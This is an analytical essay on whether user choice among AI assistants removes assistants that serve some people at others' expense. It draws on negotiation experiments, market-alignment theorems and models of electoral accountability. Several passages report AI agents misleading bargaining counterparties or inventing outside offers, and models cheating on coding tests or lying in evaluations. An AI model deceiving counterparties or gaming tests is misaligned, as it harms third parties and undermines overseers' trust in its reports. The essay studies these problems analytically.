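# Whether users' choice among AI assistants removes those that serve some people at others' expense

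## The question: who chooses, what they see and who is harmed

An AI assistant answers questions or acts for a person. It may draft letters, look for goods or book travel, and companies have begun to build assistants that buy and sell. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others compete to supply assistants, and people choose mostly by how well each one seems to serve them. Their choices may not remove an assistant that helps its user but harms someone else, although we normally expect choice to weed out bad products. People also want different things from an assistant and often cannot tell how good theirs is. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists how competition shapes which agents companies train and deploy as one of the important questions that economists have the tools to answer.

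In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of language models haggled over groceries. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and in some runs only one side knew both. In one typical exchange, a seller with a minimum of $1.29 asked $1.95 and called that a fair price. A judge model scored the better-informed agent's honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), where 1 meant misleading but technically true. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side. Other experiments found similar conduct. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports models that invented outside offers, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) quotes misleading claims from negotiations among agents running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

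At first, informed sellers gained nothing from misleading talk. They drifted towards the buyer's opening offers and ended with less than half of the surplus, the gap between the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with profit as its only goal. Training the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72 points. Under one method, the average price rose above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer would have done better not to buy. These were one-off simulated sales of cheap goods, and the result was partly due to the buyer's untrained agent, which agreed to a price it should have refused.

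If a company put that seller's agent on the market, its users would get better prices and have no reason to leave. The buyers would lose money, but they didn't choose the agent and have no subscription to cancel. They could drop only their own assistant, which misled nobody.

### Competence and alignment

An assistant's competence is how well it can do a task, whatever its goal, while its alignment concerns what that goal is and whom it serves. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who counts a system as aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". By that definition, a system can fail at the task and still be aligned. Korinek and Balwit use a broader definition that includes correct execution, but they note that some writers leave it out. The narrower definition is better here because a user who is unhappy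 with a result needs to know whether the assistant was bad at the job or was doing a different one.

An assistant can be aligned but not very competent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let agents trade their belongings for them in an office marketplace. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its strongest. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike for $38, with the same owner and the same buyer. The Haiku agents were worse at trading, but nothing suggests that they worked for anyone but their owners. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes one way that agents bargain badly: they worked out early what the other side valued, then made concessions without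 securing enough in return.

The reverse combination is familiar from online shopping. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that search well but list first the products that earn their designers the most money. The user gets a decent product but pays somewhat too much for it or misses a better one.

A shopping assistant of that kind is a favouring assistant, which benefits some people by imposing losses on others. A neutral assistant serves its users without imposing losses on anyone. The troublesome case is a misaligned but useful assistant, a favouring assistant so competent that many people would do worse with a random replacement. For example, someone who leaves a slightly dishonest shopping assistant may end up with an honest one that cannot find the right size.

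### Whose aims count

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment, based on whom a system is aligned with. A system has operator alignment, which they call direct alignment, when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment when it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects, including those who bear its externalities, which are uncompensated costs or benefits that fall on people who never agreed to them.

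Their examples show that the kind of failure depends on what the operator wants, even when the software and the damage are the same. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If that dismays him, the system lacks operator alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is social.

But the word "operator" doesn't fit a market for assistants well. Korinek and Balwit use it for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and acknowledge that these may be different parties. With a commercial assistant they usually are, because a company builds it and a customer gives it orders. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned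 when it disproportionately favours one of these parties at the expense of another, and they list six such pairs.

| Who gains | At whose expense | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve goals of its own |
| Assistant | Society | The manipulation has a social cost, such as misinformation |
| User | Society | The technology lets its user dominate other people |
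| Developer | User | The assistant manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The product benefits its maker and undermines valuable institutions |
| Society | User | The assistant unduly restricts the user for a collective goal such as national security |

Gabriel and colleagues also include harm to users or society that benefits nobody, such as when a product breaks. An assistant that causes only this kind of harm is not a favouring assistant, and its users have good reason to stop using it when it harms them.

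This scheme depends heavily on the meaning of "disproportionately", because any good bargainer leaves the other side with less than a poor one would. Korinek and Balwit point out that society lets firms take customers from each other, so an AI system can seriously harm a competitor and still count as socially aligned. Gabriel and colleagues would draw the line using principles reached through fair public deliberation, which leaves plenty of room for dispute. The profit-trained seller is an easier case than most, since its buyers ended up worse off than if they had made no deal.

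### Where the harm falls

"Society" is too broad a category for a question about customers, because it includes both users and non-users, and only users can switch to another assistant.

Sometimes an assistant treats some of its users worse than others. A shopping assistant might steer people who never compare prices towards more expensive goods and use the extra profit to fund discounts for people who do. Personalised assistants can do this easily because they may follow different rules for different users. Anonymous assistants must follow the same rules for everyone, which leaves less room for unequal treatment, but a single rule can still affect people differently. For example, an instruction to recommend one sponsor's drug does no harm to patients whom the drug suits but may do considerable harm to the others. With both kinds of assistant, the people harmed are users, so they can leave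 if they find out.

In the bargaining case, the assistant serves its user against people who use a rival assistant. Those people are customers too, and a better assistant may protect them. In Anthropic's office market, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, though the comparison is rough because the averages cover different goods. But a cheated buyer has most reason to look for an agent at least as sharp as the one that cheated them, so their next choice may well add to the demand for such agents.

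Finally, an assistant may harm people who use no assistant at all. Aguirre and colleagues retell a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has booked an anniversary dinner with his wife on the same evening that he is due to dine with a visiting secretary-general. His assistant resolves the clash by having the secretary-general's plane delayed. This is perfectly loyal to the man, but it harms the secretary-general and, presumably, everyone else on board. Gabriel and colleagues have such conduct in mind when they ask for assistants that are "loyal but not too loyal".

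Third-party harm is a loss that someone suffers because of an assistant other people use, whichever assistant that person uses. The delayed plane is an example. The polarisation from Mark's network is another, and it affects even people who have never opened an account. The buyer who haggles with a misleading agent suffers third-party harm only to the extent that no assistant the buyer could have used would have prevented the loss.

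### Selection, discipline and exit

Exit is one user's decision to stop using an assistant. It affects everyone else only through selection or discipline. Selection changes which assistants remain. With discipline, the same assistants remain, but the threat of being dropped changes how they or their providers behave.

Political theorists make much the same distinction for elections. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge contrasts voters who look for a representative who has objectives like their own, and so needs little monitoring, with voters who rely on monitoring and sanctions. She holds that the two approaches are always mixed in practice. Gehlbach's *Political Agency* (2013) surveys the formal theory, which treats voters as principals who delegate a task to a politician, their agent, as employers do to employees.

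The comparison partly applies to assistants. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* compares the alignment problem with the agency problem in economics and borrows the concept of "agency rents", a measure of what the principal loses when alignment fails. This measure captures the harm when a shopping assistant overcharges its own user, but not when a seller's agent overcharges a buyer, because the principal is then the seller, who gains. Customers can still put pressure on companies on behalf of outsiders. Korinek and Balwit mention customers who refuse to buy from AI companies that don't meet their social expectations, but doubt that informal norms are enough without law.

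Users' choices can also change an assistant without anyone threatening to leave. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users from across the political spectrum who choose among models that start out nearly identical. Each model then shifts towards the feedback of the users who chose it, and the cycle repeats. The simulated users determine both which models succeed and how they change, but each group shapes only the model it chose.

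### Three answers and two facts

One answer is that competition removes assistants that serve some people at others' expense, because a provider has to serve users to win them. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly see loyalty as a marketing advantage. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves versions of the claim about competition when some weighted combination of the competing providers' aims comes close to the user's own, a condition the paper calls market alignment.

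Users may also keep such an assistant, knowingly or not, because it does more for them than a random replacement would. This reasoning comes from the theory of elections, where voters may re-elect an able politician who favours some of them over others. Gabriel and colleagues fear a similar outcome, in which products are tuned to please users at the expense of everyone else.

The most pessimistic answer is that selection spreads misaligned systems, because systems that win resources multiply whether or not they are good for people. Those who hold this view include Hendrycks, Ely and Szentes. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will come to meet the conditions of natural selection, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) starts from that argument. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) credits Ely and Szentes with recognising this path to failure in 2024.

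These answers differ on two matters of fact, and one is what users can detect. In one version of the model by Collina and colleagues, the user works out how much benefit to expect from each assistant before choosing one. The people in Anthropic's office market fell far short of this. Compared with Haiku agents, Opus agents earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants' ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were volunteers from one company trading over small sums, so the result may not generalize. Still, they missed a plain difference in competence,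 and disloyalty should be harder to spot. How much this matters depends on how precise users need to be. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents an evolutionary model in which people can reward the AI systems that benefit them, but if they aim those rewards with less than a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all.

The other fact is whether the people harmed take part in the choice. Overcharged subscribers do. The buyer across the table chooses an assistant, but not the one that harms them. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues prove does not protect this buyer, because it covers only the benefit to an assistant's own user. Better detection would not help the secretary-general either. Even if he knew exactly whose assistant delayed his plane, he could not cancel a subscription that belongs to someone else.

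## The view that competition makes assistants serve their users

The informal argument for competition is that people buy an assistant to get things done, so they pay for one that follows instructions and drop one that pursues something else. Companies that ignore what customers want lose them to competitors. On this view, the private values of an AI company's head matter little, because customers and regulators shape the product more than its makers do.

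But customers want competence as well as obedience, and they will give up some of one to get more of the other. A chief executive may hire a capable manager who argues with instructions because an obedient but less capable one would lose the firm more money. If companies find competence easier to improve than obedience, they can win customers by improving competence alone. The argument therefore needs evidence that obedience has improved too.

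### Misalignment scores in 2025

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) agrees that AI companies are racing, but he thinks the pressure to release new models has also pushed them to build better tools for aligning those models. His evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by putting them through realistic multi-turn conversations and trying to draw out deception, sycophancy, sabotage, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour. A separate judge model then scores each conversation. According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. He credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress and calls xAI "a different story altogether", but he gives no figures.

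These scores are one model's ratings of another in staged conversations, and at least one of the companies works to improve its scores. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, welcoming an alignment metric "to hill-climb on", which means changing a model, checking its score and keeping whatever helped. This is sensible, but a model may improve faster on the test than elsewhere, and Leike himself says the metric isn't perfect.

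The models' behavior was also poor to begin with. In his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, that OpenAI's o1 often behaved deceptively in evaluations and that its successor o3 "lies a lot". These were early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Some of the later fall in the scores may have been a recovery from that stage.

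Buyers may well have caused part of the improvement, since nobody wants to pay for a coding assistant that fakes its test results. But a customer who wants help with a fraud won't reward a model for refusing. If models became less willing to help with misuse, something other than those customers must have led their makers to change them. And xAI sells in the same market as its rivals, so competition alone did not produce the improvement everywhere. The behaviours Rinehart names also don't include subtler disloyalty, such as steering a shopper towards a sponsor's product without lying.

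Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold when models become far more capable. People at Anthropic are also cautious. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by one of its researchers, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but, as its title says, considers the problem unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike's reminder that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet. The scores are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about competition.

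### How biased advisers can end up giving good advice

Collina and colleagues make a much more exact case, without assuming that any company means well. Their model has one user and several providers. The user must choose an action, such as prescribing a particular drug, and the best choice depends on facts she does not fully know. The providers' assistants have information that would help her. Each provider also gains or loses from her choice, but not in the same way she does. When she takes action a and the facts are y, her payoff is u(a, y) and the providers' payoffs are U₁(a, y), U₂(a, y) and so on. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

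Each provider commits to a conversation rule, for example by releasing a trained model. The rule fixes how its assistant will reply to anything the user might say. The user learns the providers' rules and then makes the best use of them, so a provider can influence her only through the information its assistant gives or withholds. In the simplest version of this problem, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, one sender decides in advance what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the sender's rule acts on what she hears.

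The market alignment condition holds if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action a and all possible facts y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff plus a constant, to within an error of ε, though no single provider's payoff has to match the user's.

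Collina and colleagues illustrate this with medical assistants that drug companies build or sponsor. Each assistant favours better treatment, other things being equal, but it also favours its own company's drug. Suppose that there are two drugs and that each maker gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own. For a patient who would do slightly better on drug B, the payoffs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

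| | Doctor prescribes A | Doctor prescribes B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's benefit, which is the doctor's aim | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Payoff to A's maker | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Payoff to B's maker | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two makers | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The maker of drug A would rather sell its own drug even to a patient who needs the other one. But the average of the makers' payoffs equals the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks. Subtracting 0.1 from that average gives exactly the patient's benefit, so the condition holds with ε equal to zero.

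In the version of the game closest to a market for assistants, the user works out how well she can expect to do with each assistant across all her questions, then signs up with the best one. The theorem covers Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. In every such equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant.

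Suppose the doctor chooses one of the drug makers' assistants, and it gives her worse advice than a perfectly aligned one would. If either maker adopted the perfectly aligned rule, the doctor would use that maker's assistant, and she would prescribe the same drugs whichever maker it was. In an equilibrium, neither maker can gain from this change, so the average of their payoffs cannot rise. But that average rises and falls with the doctor's payoff, which would rise, so the worse advice cannot be an equilibrium. If the average tracks her payoff only to within ε, it may overstate her current payoff and understate her payoff with aligned advice, each by up to ε, so she can lose up to 2ε.

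Providers in this model are motivated by what the user does, whether or not she uses their assistant, and not by subscription fees. The maker of drug B offers honest advice because it wants the doctor to stop prescribing drug A where B would be better.

Consulting several biased advisers is not enough by itself, as Collina and colleagues show with an example of a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but their payoffs add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel. If each adviser plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer clears every innocent client and presents half of the guilty ones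 as innocent, which leaves just enough doubt for the judge to acquit them. The judge then averages 5/3, instead of the 2 she would get with full information. She benefits from the opposing biases only if the advisers take account of each other.

In two other versions of the game, the user talks to all the assistants before she acts. In the first, she gets the same guarantee if a perfectly aligned assistant could have taught her the best action. In the second, she is less rational. She reports her beliefs honestly and picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not every time. Her guarantee is looser, and it requires her information and the assistants' to be substitutes, meaning that knowing one makes the other less valuable.

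### What the experiments tested

Companies don't publish their payoffs, so Collina and colleagues tested the market alignment condition on stand-ins. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini represented the user. It was told to answer as an everyday person with common sense, and it rated 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 100 (right). The same model, given a hundred rewordings of that instruction, represented the providers. In another test, the user's payoffs were average human ratings from the MovieLens film database, and the providers were language models given a hundred rewordings of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer.

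The researchers then looked for the weighted average of providers that best matched the user and tested it on held-out data. With all hundred providers, the average's mean squared error was lower than the best single provider's by about 52 per cent on ETHICS and 71 per cent on MovieLens. Replacing the rewordings with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar results.

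A plain average did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single provider. This weakens one reason for expecting the condition to hold. If every company aimed at the user's interest and missed in its own random direction, the misses should largely cancel in a plain average. They didn't in these tests, so the models presumably had errors in common. A suitable set of weights could still exist, and the theorem requires only that it exist, not that anyone know what the weights are.

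For a test with real people, Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys. They took 50 random respondents from each of four surveys and tried to match each person's answers by combining nine language models. The best combination consistently came closer than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

This evidence supports the modest claim that a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model does. It reveals little about what providers want. A model's answers about gender or climate do not show what its maker would like customers to buy, and rewording an instruction does not introduce a commercial interest. The tests also measured average error, while the condition limits the largest error. However, the theorem requires the condition to hold only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under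 perfectly aligned advice.

In a separate set of simulations, Collina and colleagues let providers compete, using small tables of payoffs for five or six providers. Some tables were invented, and one was based on the tastes of MovieLens users who were fans of different genres. Each provider began with the rule that would suit it best if it had no rivals, and the user picked the provider whose rule was least bad for them. The others then took turns making offers that were better for both themselves and the user, until no provider had such an offer left. The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium the user could face.

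The user usually did better than the theorem guarantees, and in a few cases she got exactly the guaranteed minimum. Much of the gain often came from adding a second provider to the first, which suggests that competition could help even in a market with few companies. But these were tiny games with known payoffs. Collina and colleagues concede that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings than theirs, so real companies may never reach one.

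### Many users with different aims

The 2025 model has a single user, who can represent many people only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) allows users to want different things, and finds that the outcome depends on whether assistants are personalised or anonymous.

Their basic condition, weak market alignment, has two parts. Each provider's payoff must be, at least roughly, a sum of separate terms, one for each user:

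Uⱼ ≈ λⱼ₁Fⱼ₁ + … + λⱼₙFⱼₙ + constant,

where Fⱼᵢ depends only on the facts and on what user i does, and the weight λⱼᵢ shows how much provider j cares about it. Each user's own payoff must then be close to some weighted combination of the providers' terms for that user. A company that wants as many people as possible to vote for a candidate fits the first part, because every vote adds to the total. A company that cares only whether the candidate wins does not fit, because the value of one vote then depends on all the others.

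If assistants are personalised, weak market alignment is enough for each user to do nearly as well, in every equilibrium, as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information common to the relevant providers. A provider can change its rule for one user without changing anyone else's, so the argument about the drug makers applies to each user separately. The result still holds if providers that don't meet the condition enter the market, as long as some group of providers does meet it.

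The argument can fail completely when the assistants are anonymous. Collina and colleagues prove this with a game. In a numerical version, two providers know a secret number between 1 and 100, and two users do not. Each user may guess the number, which is worth 1 to her if she is right, or decline, which is worth 0.05. Without help, a guess is worth 0.01 on average, so both decline. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped.

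If both providers stay silent, both users decline and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the number would have to reveal it to both users, so it would gain 1/3 and lose 2/3. Both therefore stay silent, and each user gets 0.05 instead of the 1 she could have had. Weak market alignment holds exactly throughout.

If the assistants are personalised, provider 1 can tell the number to user 1 but not to user 2, which raises its payoff to 1. Provider 2 has the same incentive to tell user 2. Both users then learn the number, and the providers end up with 1/3 each, less than when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this with an older result that firms able to set a separate price for each customer may compete away their own profits.

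The fix for the anonymous case assumes strong market alignment. Each provider in some group must have a payoff close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, with no negative weights, and every user must have a positive weight in at least one of these sums. If each of these providers can also reveal everything it knows, every user again does nearly as well as with an aligned assistant. Where the conversation is too limited for that, a provider can use the first exchange to ask the user who she is and then treat her accordingly. She has no reason to lie, and the guarantee weakens by roughly the value of the lost exchange.

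This is a strong requirement. A provider that meets it exactly may care more about some users than others, but it never gains from making all of them worse off. The drug makers do not meet it, because each has an interest that no doctor shares. In the anonymous case, then, the theorem assumes that providers are already fairly well disposed towards their users, which is much of what competition was supposed to bring about.

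New users can also remove the anonymous guarantee. In another example, a provider tells its only user everything because it gains when she does well. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, it stops telling either of them anything, and the first user's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3. With personalised assistants, the original users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

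Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA again to see how demanding the two conditions are, this time treating demographic groups as the users. Combinations of models matched the groups' answers fairly well and improved as the researchers added models. Some groups were harder to match than others, and the very conservative were the hardest of the political groups. The errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger for strong market alignment. The anonymous guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider gives a group much weight. With a single model, the factor for the worst-served political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models reduced it sharply. But even a factor of 7 would leave the guarantee very weak, because it would turn an error of 0.05 into a possible loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

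### What the guarantees take for granted

Every proof depends on the user noticing when a provider offers her something better, because if she can't notice an improvement of 0.1, no provider has a reason to offer it. Even the less rational user in these proofs, who may act clumsily, draws the right conclusions from what she hears. The participants in Anthropic's office market failed to notice when a provider offered them something better.

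The provider must also keep to the rule it showed her. Training a large model is expensive, so its weights are a fairly credible commitment. But Collina and colleagues count the safety layer and refusal policy around the model as part of the rule, and a company can change those far more cheaply. They acknowledge that assistants which change over time may need a theory that doesn't assume commitment. The problem is worse for personalised assistants, even though the 2026 results favour them. A company that uses memory to tailor its assistant to a customer could also use that memory to treat her well during the trial and less well once she has settled in.

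The condition also requires enough providers of the right kinds. The drug makers' biases cancel only if the maker of every relevant drug has an assistant on the market. If there is a third drug whose maker has none, the average of the other two is biased against it. With a bonus of 0.2, the error ε becomes 0.05 and the doctor may lose up to 0.1.

If the hope is that well-meaning companies miss in random directions, the numbers are less friendly. Collina and colleagues show that a plain average will then satisfy the condition, with a chance of failure no greater than δ, if the number of providers k satisfies

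k > ln(2mn/δ) / (2ε²),

where m is the number of possible actions and n the number of possible states of the facts. For ten actions, a hundred states, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that comes to 530 providers. Fewer may do, since the formula is a cautious one, but the market has only a handful of leading companies. The formula also assumes that their errors are independent, which the failure of plain averages in the experiments gives some reason to doubt.

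Biases that all providers share are the most serious difficulty. Suppose the doctor may also prescribe nothing, and every company gains 0.2 whenever she prescribes any drug. Every weighted average of the companies' payoffs then includes that 0.2. A company that gave honest advice would win the doctor over but lose 0.2 each time it advised her to prescribe nothing. If the patient would be better off without a drug by less than 0.2, no company has a reason to say so, and adding companies with the same bias would not change this.

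Optimists can answer that real companies earn money from each customer, so a large enough fee would make it worthwhile for a company to give up the shared 0.2 and take customers from everyone else. This answer needs a model in which providers compete for users, whereas providers in the model of Collina and colleagues care only about what the user does.

### When users depend on each other's data

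*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms whose only goal is to attract users. Each platform recommends options whose quality it does not know at first and learns from the results, so it must balance trying uncertain options against repeating those that have worked. The platforms first commit to their learning algorithms, and each user then picks one platform and stays with it.

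The optimists' view holds fully when there is one user, even if only two platforms compete for her. If either platform chose an inferior algorithm, the other could win her by choosing the best one, so in equilibrium she gets the best result that any available algorithm can give her. No market alignment condition is needed, because the platforms have no stake in what they recommend.

With many users, a platform's quality also depends on how much data its users supply. Suppose an established platform's algorithm would give a lone user a benefit of 60 but gives each of its thousand users 80. A rival's better algorithm would give a lone user 70 and each of a thousand users 95. (These numbers are also invented.) Nobody leaves the established platform, because anyone who moved alone would go from 80 to 70. They would all be better off if they moved together, but each person chooses separately.

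Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the algorithms, an equilibrium can exist at any level between the best R(1) and the best R(1,000), here between 70 and 95. It can't be lower, because individual users would then leave for a rival. The worst result is more likely when one platform arrives early, because a platform that starts with all the users keeps them as long as it gives each at least what the best rival could give a user who joined it alone.

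Requiring platforms to share their data stops any of them from making up for a poor algorithm with more data. But it also discourages experimentation, because the user who tries an uncertain option bears the risk while everyone benefits from what the platforms learn. Each user therefore prefers a platform that experiments less and relies on other people's experiments. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases with one safe option and one risky one in which platforms that adopt the same algorithm always serve users less well than they could.

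Optimists can point out that this result is still fairly favorable to users. Users never do worse than they would as the only customer of the best algorithm, and with separate data the best possible outcome is also an equilibrium. The lock-in depends on users having to move one at a time and stay with their choice, whereas people can try a second assistant without giving up the first. The gap also shrinks when users' own data adds little. If an assistant gets most of its competence from material that any company can obtain, a newcomer starts almost level with the established provider. The gap disappears in this model if users care only about the immediate result, because what a platform learns from other users comes too late to matter to them.

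A provider can use the gap for its own purposes. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a platform with other income, such as payments for recommending certain content, may settle towards the lower end. In the example, the established platform could lower its service from 80 to 70 to please advertisers and still keep all its users. This also limits the optimists' answer about shared biases, because the fear of losing customers restrains a provider only once its service falls to the point where they would leave, and a data advantage lowers that point.

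### Whose aims the guarantees cover

These results all concern the user's own aims. The patients in the drug example do well because their doctor wants them to. If the doctor cared only about her commission, and the providers' payoffs averaged out to that commission, then under the same theorem she would still get an assistant nearly as good at earning it as a perfectly loyal one.

The 2026 extension includes many users, but each user's payoff depends on the facts and her own action, not on what other users do. The buyer who haggles with someone else's misleading agent is therefore still unprotected.

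## What elections show about keeping useful but partial politicians

The guarantees for competing assistants assume that a user can work out what each assistant will do for her before she signs up. Voters are in a worse position, because candidates can promise anything, no court will enforce their promises, and the winner's decisions also bind people who voted for someone else. Much of the theory of elections is therefore about how much control voters have if they can only look at a politician's record and decide whether to re-elect her.

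In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) calls one person accountable to another if she is understood to be obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish her for how she does it. Politicians are accountable to electorates in this sense, but the people in an electorate may want different things from the same politician.

### The threat of losing office

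In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) assumes that voters have the same tastes, incomes and tax bills, so they agree on how much the government should spend. The officeholder wants to spend more because she profits when the government overpays its contractors. The contractors may contribute to her campaign, send business to her law firm or promise her a job. Barro calls these gains political income.

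Voters can see how much she spends, so they set a ceiling and re-elect her only if she stays under it. A very low ceiling would backfire, because she would ignore it, take what she could and leave. To find the lowest ceiling that works, let M be the most political income she could take in one term, S her salary and w what she would earn outside politics. Let d be the present value of one unit of income that arrives a term later. If the ceiling leaves her a political income of P, she will respect it as long as

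M − P ≤ d(M + S − w).

The left side is what she gives up this term by behaving. The right side is what she would lose by missing another term, in which she could take the full M before retiring. The least that voters must let her keep is therefore

P = (1 − d)M + d(w − S).

Suppose M is 100, her salary is 50, her outside income is 60 and d is 0.8. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) Voters can push her political income down to 28, unless spending reaches the level they want before that. If they raised her salary to 60, they could push her political income down to 20, because she would have more to lose. Barro concludes that voters will generally want to pay politicians more than it takes to attract candidates. Longer terms have the opposite effect to higher pay, because they delay the punishment.

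This control disappears in a politician's last term. If she plans to retire after it, she takes the full 100. Barro suggests that political parties might restrain her by offering later appointments to people who behaved well. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, thinks the problem extends to earlier terms. If everyone knows which term will be her last, voters won't re-elect her to it. She then has nothing to lose in the term before, so voters won't re-elect her to that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that politicians have no fixed final term, and suggests thinking of them as parties that last indefinitely.

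He also drops the assumption that voters can see what the politician does. They see only how well things turned out, which depends partly on luck. In his model, performance is effort multiplied by circumstances. The incumbent sees the circumstances before she decides how hard to work, but voters never learn them. Their rule is to re-elect her if performance reaches a threshold K and otherwise replace her.

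Suppose circumstances, written θ, are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. To reach the threshold, the incumbent needs an effort of K/θ. Any more would be wasted, since it wouldn't make her re-election any more certain. If she decides not to reach it, she may as well do nothing. Let D be what keeping office is worth to her, measured in the effort she would spend to keep it. She works only if K/θ is no greater than D, which means only if θ is at least K/D. The chance of that is 1 − K/D, so the average performance that voters get in a term is

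K(1 − K/D).

If D is 40, three possible thresholds work out like this:

| Threshold | Worst circumstances in which she still works | Chance that she reaches it | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 50% | 10 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 25% | 7.5 |

The best threshold is half of D. If voters ask for less, the politician makes less effort than she would have been willing to make. If they ask for more, she gives up too often. Even with the best threshold, they dismiss her half the time, although any replacement would have done the same in her place.

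But D depends on the thresholds that voters will set later, because an office is worth more if it is easier to keep. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment with the same title as Ferejohn's paper, show that he overlooked this when he concluded that voters should use the same threshold in every term. Voters do better to start strict and become more lenient, because the prospect of easier re-election later makes the incumbent work harder now. If circumstances are uniformly distributed, the burden of effort rises in proportion to effort, and dismissed politicians can never return, the chance of re-election starts at 50 per cent and climbs towards about 68 per cent. Voters who are lenient with an established politician may therefore be following a sensible policy, even if her recent record doesn't seem to deserve it.

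Ferejohn also argues that voters have less control when only two parties compete. A party that loses office expects to return as soon as its rival disappoints voters, so it has little to fear from losing. His proof uses the equation that Gieczewski and Li correct, but the intuition doesn't depend on it.

### When each voter looks after herself

So far the voters have acted as one. Ferejohn then lets the incumbent divide what she produces among them however she likes. Each voter announces how much they want and votes for the incumbent if they get it.

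Suppose three voters ask an incumbent for 10, 8 and 6. She needs only two votes, so she meets the two smallest demands, for a total of 14, and gives nothing to the voter who asked for 10. That voter would have done better to ask for 7, but then the voter who asked for 8 would be left out and would have reason to ask for less as well. The demands stop falling only when everyone asks for nothing, so the incumbent does no work and still wins.

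Electing a challenger wouldn't help voters. She could promise a majority something better, but voters know that once in office she would face the same temptation as the incumbent. The incumbent ends up favouring nobody, yet she keeps her job because each voter is trying to be among the people she favours.

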